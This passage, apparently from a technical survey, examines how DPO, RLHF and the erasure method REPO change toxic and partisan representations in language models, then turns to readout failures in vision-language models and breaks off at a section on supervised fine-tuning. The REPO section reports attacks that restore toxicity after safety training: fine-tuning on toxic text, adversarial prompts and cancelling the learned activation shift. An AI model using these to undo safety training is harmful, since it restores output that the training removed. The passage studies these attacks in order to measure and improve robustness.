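Lee and colleagues attribute this to an offset, a consistent shift in the vector $x$ that reaches the toxic neurons. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key vector $(1,0)$ and $x$ is $(0.5,2)$. Their dot product is 0.5, so the neuron is active. If training shifts $x$ by $(-0.8,0)$, the dot product becomes −0.3 and the neuron adds almost nothing, even though its weights have not changed.

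The offset comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contribute to it because of GPT-2's activation function. Most neurons are inactive on any given input, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the change to its value vector. Each inactive neuron therefore adds a small amount in the direction of the offset, and these amounts add up. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty behind DPO keeps the changes small and widely spread, but they did not test this. They also restored the toxic behaviour, which supports their conclusion that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it.

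### Why a few toxic neurons are not enough

Lee later helped correct part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models on the same pairs and measured how much of DPO's effect comes from changes in the toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe to their average values in the DPO-trained model. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this patch should have reproduced most of its effect.

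| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Activations edited, no training | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The original explanation works best in GPT-2, the small, old model for which Lee and colleagues proposed it, but even there it leaves about three quarters of the effect unexplained.

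In the fuller account, DPO changes how much nearly every neuron contributes to toxicity. If $w$ is the toxic direction, scaled to length 1, neuron $i$ contributes $m_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$, where $m_i$ is its activation and $v_i$ its value vector. Lowering the activation reduces this contribution if the value vector points towards $w$, and raising it does so if the vector points away. For example, if $v_i\cdot w=-0.5$, raising $m_i$ from 1 to 1.2 changes the contribution from −0.5 to −0.6. Neurons fall into four groups, according to the direction of their value vector and whether their activation is positive or negative before DPO. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons that point towards $w$ and have positive activations. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more, leaving a net reduction.

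Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. This confirms that the effect is spread very widely. The groups are the four possible combinations of signs, and together they contain every neuron whose contribution fell, so the result is not evidence of four separate mechanisms. The patch leaves out the neurons that DPO pushed the other way, which probably explains why it can do better than DPO.

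Yang and colleagues used the finding to imitate DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, raising or lowering each one to reduce toxicity. The toxicity scores matched DPO's in Llama and were lower in the other three models, but the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped 6% to 11% less with the real text than they did under DPO. The analysis assumes that toxicity lies along one direction. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron often pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, and the grouping no longer worked.

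### DPO as a shift along one direction

If DPO changes so many neurons so slightly, the changes might still add up to something simple. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO amounts to adding nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the prompt. Their derivation starts from the last layer. Let $h$ be the final vector for a prompt, and let $e_w$ and $e_l$ be the vocabulary entries of the preferred and rejected responses. The model turns the products $h\cdot e$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common total. The total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

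$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=h\cdot(e_w-e_l)=h\cdot v .$$

With $\Delta$ for the same difference under the frozen copy, the DPO loss and its gradient become

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h\cdot v-\Delta)\big),\qquad \nabla_h\mathcal L=-\beta\big(1-\sigma(\beta(h\cdot v-\Delta))\big)\,v .$$

The factor in front of $v$ is always negative, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to move $h$ along $v$.

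The derivation needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the model scores each response from a single final vector, which is true only of responses one token long. In a longer response every token has its own vector, and once the two responses diverge, their words no longer share a context, so the totals no longer cancel. The vocabulary entries also have to stay fixed during training, as they did in the experiments. Because $v$ differs from pair to pair, a shared direction emerges only if the differences between preferred and rejected responses resemble one another. The result is also not specific to DPO, since any loss that depends on the gap between two words' scores has a gradient along $v$ at this point in the network, including losses that would thoroughly reorganise the layers below.

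The case for a single shift therefore rests on measurements by Raina and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on two public preference datasets and averaged the change in its final vector over many prompts. For most prompts, the change had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.96 with this average. When the researchers decomposed the changes into independent directions, the second was less than a tenth as strong as the first. The changes were most concentrated along the first direction in layers 22 to 30. Subtracting the average shift took the model most of the way back to its earlier behaviour.

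These results fit the consistent offset in GPT-2, but they don't establish Raina and colleagues' further conclusion that DPO teaches a model how to behave and not what to believe. Raina and colleagues scored responses for toxicity, truthfulness, helpfulness and similarity to reference answers, none of which measures belief. A common shift in the last layer is also compatible with many different changes in how the model processes a prompt.

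Later work also complicates the claim that one direction is enough. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed the change in weights instead of activations. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, here with at most 64 independent directions. In 12 settings with Qwen and Llama models, covering DPO and GRPO, a few directions came to dominate the correction, but the others remained. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effective number of directions fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in training and ended at 42.0.

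Zhang and colleagues then applied parts of the correction separately. The 16 strongest directions produced nearly all of the visible change in behaviour, while the rest alone left the model close to where it started. But when they restricted training to those 16 directions, the model did not reach the full result, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The tasks were small problems that a program could check and did not involve toxicity. These findings do not directly contradict Raina and colleagues, since a weight change with many directions can still move typical activations mostly one way. They do suggest that a single vector describes the outcome of preference fine-tuning better than it describes the learning process.

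### Partisan stance in Llama 3.1

Swear words are easy to locate because they have their own vocabulary entries, but political stance is less tied to particular words. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the base version of the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, which has only learned to predict text, with the Instruct version, which has also been through instruction tuning and RLHF.

Tam trained a probe on the Instruct model's activations at layer 18 for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scores the Republican tweet higher 93.5% of the time. Tam then gave the base and Instruct models 84 unfinished sentences, mostly on political, historical or scientific subjects, and measured where their activations fell along the probe's direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The Instruct model's scores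 ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so their variance was about 91% lower.

The sentence "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." has the highest base score and alone accounts for more than a quarter of the base model's variance. The base model completed it in the foundation's own voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The Instruct model called the foundation "a conservative think tank" and then listed its positions.

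Tam's probe comes from the Instruct model, so a base model's score on it may not measure partisanship at all. Tam acknowledges this and interprets only the Instruct model's scores politically. Even those need careful interpretation, because nearly all of them are on the Republican side although the model's answers are balanced. Tam traced part of this skew to a feature for formal, list-like writing, which Republicans in the sample happened to use more often, so the probe partly measures style.

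To look at content more directly, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer-18 activations for the tweets and identified five features that correspond to political rhetoric, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. On the 84 sentences, these features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. The Instruct model activated only 244 different features across all the sentences, compared with 706 for the base model.

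Tam then steered both models on 12 of the sentences by adding feature directions to layer 18. With the anti-Biden feature at full strength, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model described what the programmes are for. With the progressive feature, the base model argued for the programmes and the Instruct model again described them. Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan features in place but stopped them from affecting the text.

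The steering test supports a weaker conclusion. Tam notes that the partisan scores moved by the same amount in both models and takes this as a sign that the representation still responds. But if $d$ is the added direction and $w$ the probe's, then

$$(h+\alpha d)\cdot w-h\cdot w=\alpha\,d\cdot w,$$

which does not involve the model at all. The scores had to move equally. The path to the text is not completely cut either, because in Tam's earlier work, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction did reverse its stance on some questions. The training seems to have made the model much less sensitive to single partisan features. The comparison also cannot attribute this to RLHF, since instruction tuning alone might teach a model to treat an unfinished sentence as a request for information.

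The probe separates the parties' tweets in the Instruct model's activations, which is the best evidence that the model still represents partisanship after training. The Heritage Foundation answer also supports this, because the model had to use the fact that the foundation is conservative to describe it neutrally.

### Erasing the representation with REPO

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, regard a remaining representation as a weakness that attackers can exploit. Their method, REPO, uses the same toxic and non-toxic pairs as Lee and colleagues, but its loss acts on activations. A discriminator, a small network with two layers, reads the vector for each token at the end of the last transformer block and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a toxic text. The language model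 learns to make this impossible:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{disc}}(\theta,\theta_d),\qquad \min_{\theta_d}\;\mathcal L_{\text{disc}}(\theta,\theta_d).$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's average error per token. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights $\theta_d$ to reduce this error and the language model's weights $\theta$ to increase it. If the language model's training fully succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than output 50% for every token. A model could reach that point by ruining its activations, so the retain term $\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises any drift from the original model's next-token probabilities on non-toxic text. The setting $\alpha$ balances the two aims.

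Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with DPO and several other methods on GPT-2 and the base version of Gemma 2B. They then tried to bring the toxicity back by fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, searching for adversarial prompts, and cancelling the average change training had made to the activations. The table gives toxicity scores on prompts outside the training data.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium, DPO | GPT-2 medium, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO |
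|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After training | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| After fine-tuning on toxic text | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| With adversarial prompts | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| With the average change cancelled | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

Without an attack, REPO is only slightly better than DPO. The largest difference appears in GPT-2 under adversarial prompts, which made the DPO model more toxic than it had been before training but hardly affected the REPO model. On Gemma, the same attack had little effect on either model. In GPT-2, cancelling the average change raised toxicity by 0.102 after REPO and 0.091 after DPO, so much of REPO's effect there also behaves like a removable shift.

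The measured side effects are small. On GPT-2 small, perplexity rose from 28.0 to 28.2. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 41.8% to 42.2% with either method. The discriminator adds almost no computation to training. When it was given averages over short segments instead of individual tokens, the changes spread to harmless words and the balance between toxicity and fluency got worse.

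REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, particularly in later layers, but the key and value vectors of the most toxic neurons hardly changed under either method. REPO had a stronger effect on how active those neurons were. If the nearly unchanged vectors are evidence that DPO merely bypasses toxicity, they are evidence of much the same for REPO, and the two methods differ in how thoroughly they keep the vectors inactive. The evidence is limited to small base models, and a single automated tool scored toxicity.

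### Recognising toxicity requires representing it

GPT-2's abusive continuations came from how it used its representation of the prompt, not from misperception or a readout failure. Abusive text on the web often does continue abusively, the model had represented what kind of text it was continuing, and that representation shaped its output. DPO changed how the model used that information, and toxicity on ordinary prompts fell by more than half. This weakens the case for erasure, which depends on inferring that the fault remains if the representation does.

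A representation that remains after fine-tuning is still a risk if someone can alter the model's weights or activations, or search for prompts that undo the training. The GPT-2 comparison shows that this risk can be large. Tam suggests that the representation could also matter in ordinary use, if a model infers a user's political party from the conversation and drifts towards it, but the experiments include no such conversations.

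Erasing it has a cost of its own. Suppose $T$ records whether a passage is toxic, $h$ is the model's representation of the passage, and $g(h)$ is anything that later layers compute from $h$ alone. Information theory guarantees that

$$I(T;g(h))\le I(T;h),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If erasure brings the right-hand side to zero, nothing computed from $h$ can tell toxic passages from harmless ones. Such a model could not moderate a forum, warn a user that a message is threatening, or notice that a translation had lost an insult. The erasure would have replaced a fault in behaviour with a misperception.

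It is not known whether REPO does this, because Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not test whether their edited models still recognise toxic text. They might, because the discriminator reads the output of the last block, which the model uses only to predict the next token. When the model later has to judge a passage, its attention heads read the passage's vectors from earlier layers. REPO changes those layers less than the later ones, so they may keep enough information for recognition, and also enough for an attacker to exploit. The outcome also depends heavily on whether a model uses the same features to recognise toxic text and to produce it. Lee and colleagues chose their toxic value vectors for their similarity to a probe that recognises toxic comments, so in GPT-2 the features for recognition and production at least overlap.

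The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from filtering pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) removed varying amounts of toxic text before training. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it, and filtering lowered performance on most kinds of question answering. A survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), reports that detoxifying training data also marginalises minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. These results show only that erasing a feature from a trained model could have similar drawbacks, because removing data before training is a different intervention.

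*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) increased the amount of toxic text in the training data. The models became better at classifying toxic content, and their internal features for toxicity became less entangled with other features. They wrote more toxic text at first, but detoxification methods then worked better on them. Too much toxic data, however, could make toxicity harder to steer.

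## Vision-language models that encode a detail and still answer wrongly

Unlike GPT-2's abusive text, many of the mistakes vision-language models make about pictures apparently come from readout failures. These models consist of separate parts, so researchers can check what each part passes to the next.

### Encoder, connector and language model

A connector, usually a small network, sits between the image encoder and the language model. It converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model expects. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) gives a formula for the whole computation, here with simpler symbols:

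$$H = F\big([\phi(E(I));\,T]\big).$$

Here $I$ is the picture, $E$ the encoder, $\phi$ the connector, $T$ the text and $F$ the language model. The square brackets join picture and text into one sequence, and $H$ is the resulting activations, from which the model generates its words. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model. Its encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 patches and computes 1,280 numbers for each. The connector then merges neighbouring patches in groups of four, so the language model receives 64 vectors of 2,048 numbers.

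The picture usually comes before the question, and each position in the language model can use information only from earlier positions. As Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, the picture's vectors are therefore the same whatever the user asks. The encoder has to preserve any detail the answer might need before the model processes the question.

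Researchers can run probes after the encoder, after the connector and at each layer of the language model. If a detail is missing from the encoder's output, the later parts can only guess it, and the error is a misperception. If a probe finds the detail in everything the language model receives and the answer is still wrong, the error arises in the language model. Probe accuracy can rise from one part to the next because later processing, though it cannot add information, may make it easier for a simple probe to extract.

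*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) applies this method to three older models and Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Score (%) | Probe on encoder | Probe after connector | Probe on language model's output | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 90.2 |

All three encoders capture nearly all the information the task needs. In BLIP-2, the probe's score falls sharply inside the language model. In InstructBLIP, the information is still present at the end, but the generated text often doesn't reflect it. LLaVA-1.5 loses little information at any stage.

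### BlindTest

Interest in this kind of failure grew after Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, introduced BlindTest, seven tasks they considered trivial for people. The tasks include judging whether two circles overlap, counting the crossings of two lines and naming the circled letter in a word. Four leading commercial models averaged 58% at the time, where guessing would give 24%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The four models averaged 87% on the two-circle task, where guessing would give 50%.

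Some errors look like answers from memory. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted pictures of more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" 99.7% of the time, probably because the arrangement resembles the Olympic logo. Most models did better when the shapes were farther apart. Longer reasoning didn't help. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.8%, and its reasoning version scored 71.6%.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores apply to systems from 2024 and early 2025, not to current ones. The underlying concern remains, though. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer to a classic optical illusion even after someone edits the picture so that the answer should change.

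Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also trained linear probes on two small open models, using the circle and line-crossing tasks. The probes were at least 99.4% accurate both before and after the connector. The full models got 73% and 84% of the circle pictures right, but only 33% and 38% of the line pictures, where guessing would give 33%.

This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of such pictures, while the models answered without task-specific training. It shows that the information was present, but not that the language model could have used it without similar training. The encoders of the commercial models were also not accessible for probing. A comparison of two versions of LLaVA-OneVision with the same encoder also supports the paper's diagnosis. The version with a 72-billion-parameter language model averaged 45.9% on BlindTest, and the one with a half-billion-parameter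 language model averaged 18.8%.

### The encoder alone against the whole model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison, because most of its readouts needed no training. In one task, the model sees a marked point in one picture and must find the matching point among four candidates in another. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vectors for the marked patches and chose the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the reference. Only the depth task, which asks which of two objects is closer, needed a trained readout.

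They tested four existing models, each combining a different encoder with the same language model. The table shows the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures. In the last column, the model received a blank picture.

| Accuracy (%), DINOv2 | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching points across lighting or viewpoint | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
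| Depth | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd object out, in 3D | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The full model did far worse than its own encoder on every task, and on most tasks it did little or no better with the picture than with a blank one. The distribution of its multiple-choice answers also hardly changed when the picture was missing.

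Training had changed only the connector in these four models, so the language model had never adapted to pictures and its failure is not very surprising. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on three widely used models whose encoders had been trained along with the rest, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, and found the same kind of drop. Part of any such drop may come from the test format. *Blinded by Language* reports that models trail their vision backbones by 10–15% on tasks such as object recognition, and notes that open-ended answers also lose points for formatting errors. It also found that adding a language model helped with counting and relations between objects.

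Fu and colleagues then tested possible causes. Using probes, they found the visual information in the connector and through most of the language model, though probe accuracy sometimes fell sharply in the final layer. Next, they added as many as ten trainable vectors to the prompt, in case the models had misunderstood the question, but this improved accuracy only slightly.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, each with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of trainable parameters. Training the language model helped most on nearly all tasks, and it increased the model's attention to the marked points, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. The vectors the language model receives from the picture do not change while it trains alone, so any visual detail it learns to use must already have been in them. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining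 supports a readout failure by the same reasoning.

Training also weakened the model's preference for certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this preference with the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|,$$

where $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the shares of letter $a$ in the two sets. For matching object parts, the distance fell from 0.337 to 0.078 when they trained the language model but rose to about 0.39 when they trained either of the other parts. All of this training used only the correct answer as its signal, so output-level feedback can repair a readout failure when the task demands the neglected detail.

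### Where visual information fades

Liu and colleagues studied the visual information inside the language model's attention heads. In each head, every position in the picture has a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information the head copies from it. They tested the values on six tasks, such as outlining objects and matching points between pictures. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the best values scored 46.1 on matching object parts, compared with 36.9 for the connector's output. The language model had made the visual information easier to use, although 46.1 is an optimistic estimate because it is the best result from all heads and layers.

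Object outlines were clearest in the values around layers 14 and 15 and much less clear in later layers, which Liu and colleagues suggest mainly produce text. This decline need not cause an error, because the positions that hold the question can copy a detail from the middle layers before it fades. Questions about art style provide more direct evidence of a readout failure. In 33.3% of cases, the language model contained the correct information but did not express it in its answer.

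Some visual information is lost before it reaches the language model. LLaVA-OneVision's developers trained an existing encoder, SigLIP, further as part of the full model. The original SigLIP outperformed the connector's output on all six tasks. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the encoder's further training from that of the connector, but together they gave the language model poorer visual information than SigLIP could have supplied.

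*From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) describes a clearer case of output training weakening a representation. It compares a vision-language model with a version further trained to produce robot actions. A probe that estimates depth did worse on the robot version at all 36 layers of the language model. In the original, depth was easiest to recover in the last layers, so the late decline Liu and colleagues observed does not occur in every model.

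### Details without names

Details may go unused because the language model handles pictures largely through words. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *VLMs Need Words*. They compared points on objects that have common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, with points that don't, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. They also compared common shapes with randomly generated squiggles, and celebrities with invented faces. In each case, the model had to choose which of four options matched a reference. The last column of the table shows how often the correct option's activations were the most similar to the reference's, at whichever layer of the language model gave the best result.

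| Accuracy (%), Qwen3VL-8B | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Readout of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object points with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object points without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Invented shapes | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrity faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The gap between the activations and the better of the two answers was wider for things without names. Written reasoning made the model much worse at matching invented shapes, apparently because it described them inaccurately and then relied on the descriptions. But the activations also distinguish unnamed things less well, so weaker encoding probably explains part of the difference. One of the smaller models, InternVL3.5-2B, had a wider gap for named points than for unnamed ones.

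Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens to see whether names appear inside the model. This method compares intermediate activations with the vocabulary as if they came from the last layer. For a patch of a star in Gemma3-12B, the closest words were unrelated up to about layer 30, then included "triangle" and "pointed", and finally became "star". For an invented shape, the lens produced "legs".

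The researchers then taught two models names for the invented shapes. The training tasks used one picture at a time and never asked the model to match shapes between pictures. Accuracy on the matching task still rose:

| Accuracy on invented shapes (%) | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Names of objects, such as "cup" | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| Names of people, such as "John" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
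| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |

Even a meaningless label helped, which is good evidence that the models match things by name. But the training also gave them more practice with the shapes, and it may have improved the representation as well, since Qwen's 86.0% is higher than the 74.2% achieved by the readout of its activations before training. It is also unclear why the two models benefited from different kinds of names.

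The models did not need names to improve. When Shahgir and colleagues instead fine-tuned them directly on 1,000 matching problems with squiggles, Qwen's accuracy rose to 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. On mazes, which it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 28.6% to 90.5% for grids of size 5 and from 24.0% to 62.8% for size 10. Qwen also improved by 16 points on faces and 10.7 points on object parts, while Gemma improved by 8.7 and 5.8 points on the same tasks.

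This transfer suggests that the models had learned to compare pictures, since they had no learned labels for the mazes. The logit lens points the same way. For two shapes whose patches produce the word sets $A$ and $B$, Shahgir and colleagues computed the Jaccard distance

$$D_J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no word in common. Direct fine-tuning led to smaller distances than teaching object names did, although it produced higher accuracy. The lens uses only the single closest word for each patch, so it could miss internal labels that correspond to no word. Even so, the experiment shows that training on answers can teach a more general visual skill when the answers cannot be reached through familiar names.

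### Slant reported in round numbers

Some details are hard to name because they vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues showed models pictures of dotted surfaces and asked for the angle of slant, which a viewer can judge only from how the dots change in size and shape. People underestimate such angles, but their estimates change smoothly with the true slant. The models mostly gave one of a few values, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the picture showed. More detailed prompts and four worked examples did not help.

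The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the vectors that the language model receives, averaged over the picture. They measured its success with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\hat s_i)^2}{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the true slant in picture $i$, $\hat s_i$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar s$ is the average slant. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. On new pictures, $R^2$ was 0.828 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.890 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.893 for PaliGemma-3B. The probes' estimates varied almost continuously.

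Within Qwen's encoder, $R^2$ rose from 0.329 after the first layer to 0.879 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.769 by the last. The connector raised it to 0.828. The slant is therefore somewhat harder to recover from the encoder's last layer than from its middle layers, but the loss is far too small to explain answers that barely depend on the slant.

Zhang and colleagues also disabled each of the 576 attention heads in Qwen's language model, one at a time, but none of these changes produced graded answers. Fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled pictures worked much better. The results below are for 400 new pictures.

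| Passes over the training data | 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 48.3° | 18.9° | 5.6° | 4.7° |
| Number of different answers | 3 | 38 | 70 | 171 |
| Pictures given the most common answer | 208 | 114 | 30 | 10 |

After 100 passes, the model still favoured certain values, but they lay close to the true slant. Its average error was also much lower than the linear probe's 14.5°, although both had learned from the same pictures, so the probe had evidently missed some of the available information. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the original fault comes from training models to predict separate text tokens, which does not directly reward nearly correct numbers, but they did not test this.

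### When the encoder lacks the detail

The encoder is sometimes the weak part. *Response Wide Shut?* also reports that encoders capture the arrangement of objects poorly, which lowers performance on spatial tasks. When InternVL's encoder did not provide enough information for one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, the full model failed too. Fu and colleagues also note that people still outperform vision models at judging 3D shape, so better encoders remain worth developing.

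Image resolution can matter too. *SemVink* (2025) examines images that contain a hidden word or object, which people can often see by squinting. The models it tested recognised the hidden content when the picture was small enough for that content to span 6 or 10 consecutive image tokens, but not when it spanned 666. At high resolution, the models attended to background details instead. Shrinking the picture fixed the problem without any training, but shrinking caused the misperception in the medicine-label example, so no single resolution suits every picture.

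A language model can make up for some weaknesses in the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied how well models identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, which are often hard to recognise without the rest of the body. They blocked attention between the part and the rest of the picture in the encoder, in the language model or in both, and used the logit lens to measure how highly the correct word ranked.

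Blocking attention in the language model alone made little difference, so the language model normally relies on what the encoder has already computed. Blocking it in both made many parts much harder to identify. With attention blocked only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss by combining the patches itself, because the other patches still contained the context that the part lacked. Combining patches would not restore a decimal point that had disappeared from all of them. The experiment also measured internal word rankings rather than the accuracy of answers.

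### Choosing a repair

If the encoder has lost a detail, the options are to change the resolution, use a better encoder or train the existing one further. Rewarding the language model for correct answers would then mainly teach it to guess. If the detail does reach the language model, a better encoder may help little, which is why Fu and colleagues doubt that the common practice of combining several encoders would solve the failures they found.

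Fine-tuning the language model on tasks that require the detail is then the obvious first choice. The training examples must be ones the model cannot answer from memory or from a preference for certain letters. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* recommends training models to reverse their answer when an edit to the picture reverses the correct answer. This method still uses only outputs. Developers can also add a perception reward. However, Fu and colleagues do not offer training on each task as a general solution, and Shahgir and colleagues' results show that models can improve much less on new tasks than on the original one.

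Another approach makes existing information more prominent while the model runs. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) uses attention in deep layers to find the relevant regions of a picture and masks others. This raised accuracy in four model families without training, which is consistent with the models having located the evidence but made too little use of it. Liu and colleagues found that placing text before the picture can improve the visual representations inside the language model, because the picture's vectors can then incorporate information from the text.

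Training can also target the representation directly. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) did this in *A Failure of Imagination* for a related problem, in which a model handles pictures well but does not apply its visual abilities to text. They gave vision-language models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each it would produce. The models did well when they saw the finished drawing. When they saw only the code, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from, and probes found no more visual structure in their activations than in those of the text-only models.

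Because the structure is missing, this is closer to a misperception than to a readout failure. Singh and colleagues corrected it with self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the activations it has when given better input. Here, one copy of the model receives the drawing, and another learns to produce the same activations from the code alone. Training included neither the counting question nor its answers, but accuracy on the text version improved, even for drawings more complex than those in training. The method needs matching pairs of text and pictures and would not help a model that misreads the drawing itself.

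## Visual reasoning trained on final answers, and with rewards for perception

Fu and colleagues could repair a readout failure with correct answers alone because their tasks required little beyond seeing. Many visual problems also need a long chain of deduction, so a reward for the final answer has to train perception and reasoning at once. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each skill a model learns this way, using two kinds of puzzle for which a program can check the two skills separately.

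### Graph colouring and Sudoku from pictures

In the graph-colouring task, a picture shows seven to nine points, some joined by lines. The model has to colour the points so that no two joined points share a colour, using as few colours as possible. In the Sudoku task, the picture shows a partly filled grid of handwritten digits. In both tasks, the model first writes down what it sees, as a list of lines or a grid of numbers, and then reasons towards a solution. Wu and colleagues generated every picture from text, so they had an exact transcription of each one.

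The perception score is the share of transcriptions that match the true grid exactly, so one misread digit makes the whole transcription count as wrong. The end-to-end score is the share of puzzles the model solves from the picture.

Reasoning is harder to score, because a model that misreads a puzzle goes on to reason about the wrong one. Checking the solution against the model's own transcription would not fix this, since a model could raise its score by misreading hard puzzles as easy ones. Wu and colleagues instead ran a counterfactual test. They replaced the model's transcription with the true one, $p^*$, and let the model continue from there:

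$$r' \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid x,\,p^*),\qquad a_r=\mathrm{Acc}(r'\mid p^*).$$

Here $x$ is the picture and the question, $r'$ is the reasoning the model writes after the true transcription, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 if that reasoning solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. The average of $a_r$ over the test puzzles measures how well the model reasons when given the true transcription.

The experiments used two open models with 2 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B. Each task had 2,000 worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, 16,000 puzzles for reinforcement learning and 500 for testing.

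### Token imbalance in supervised fine-tuning

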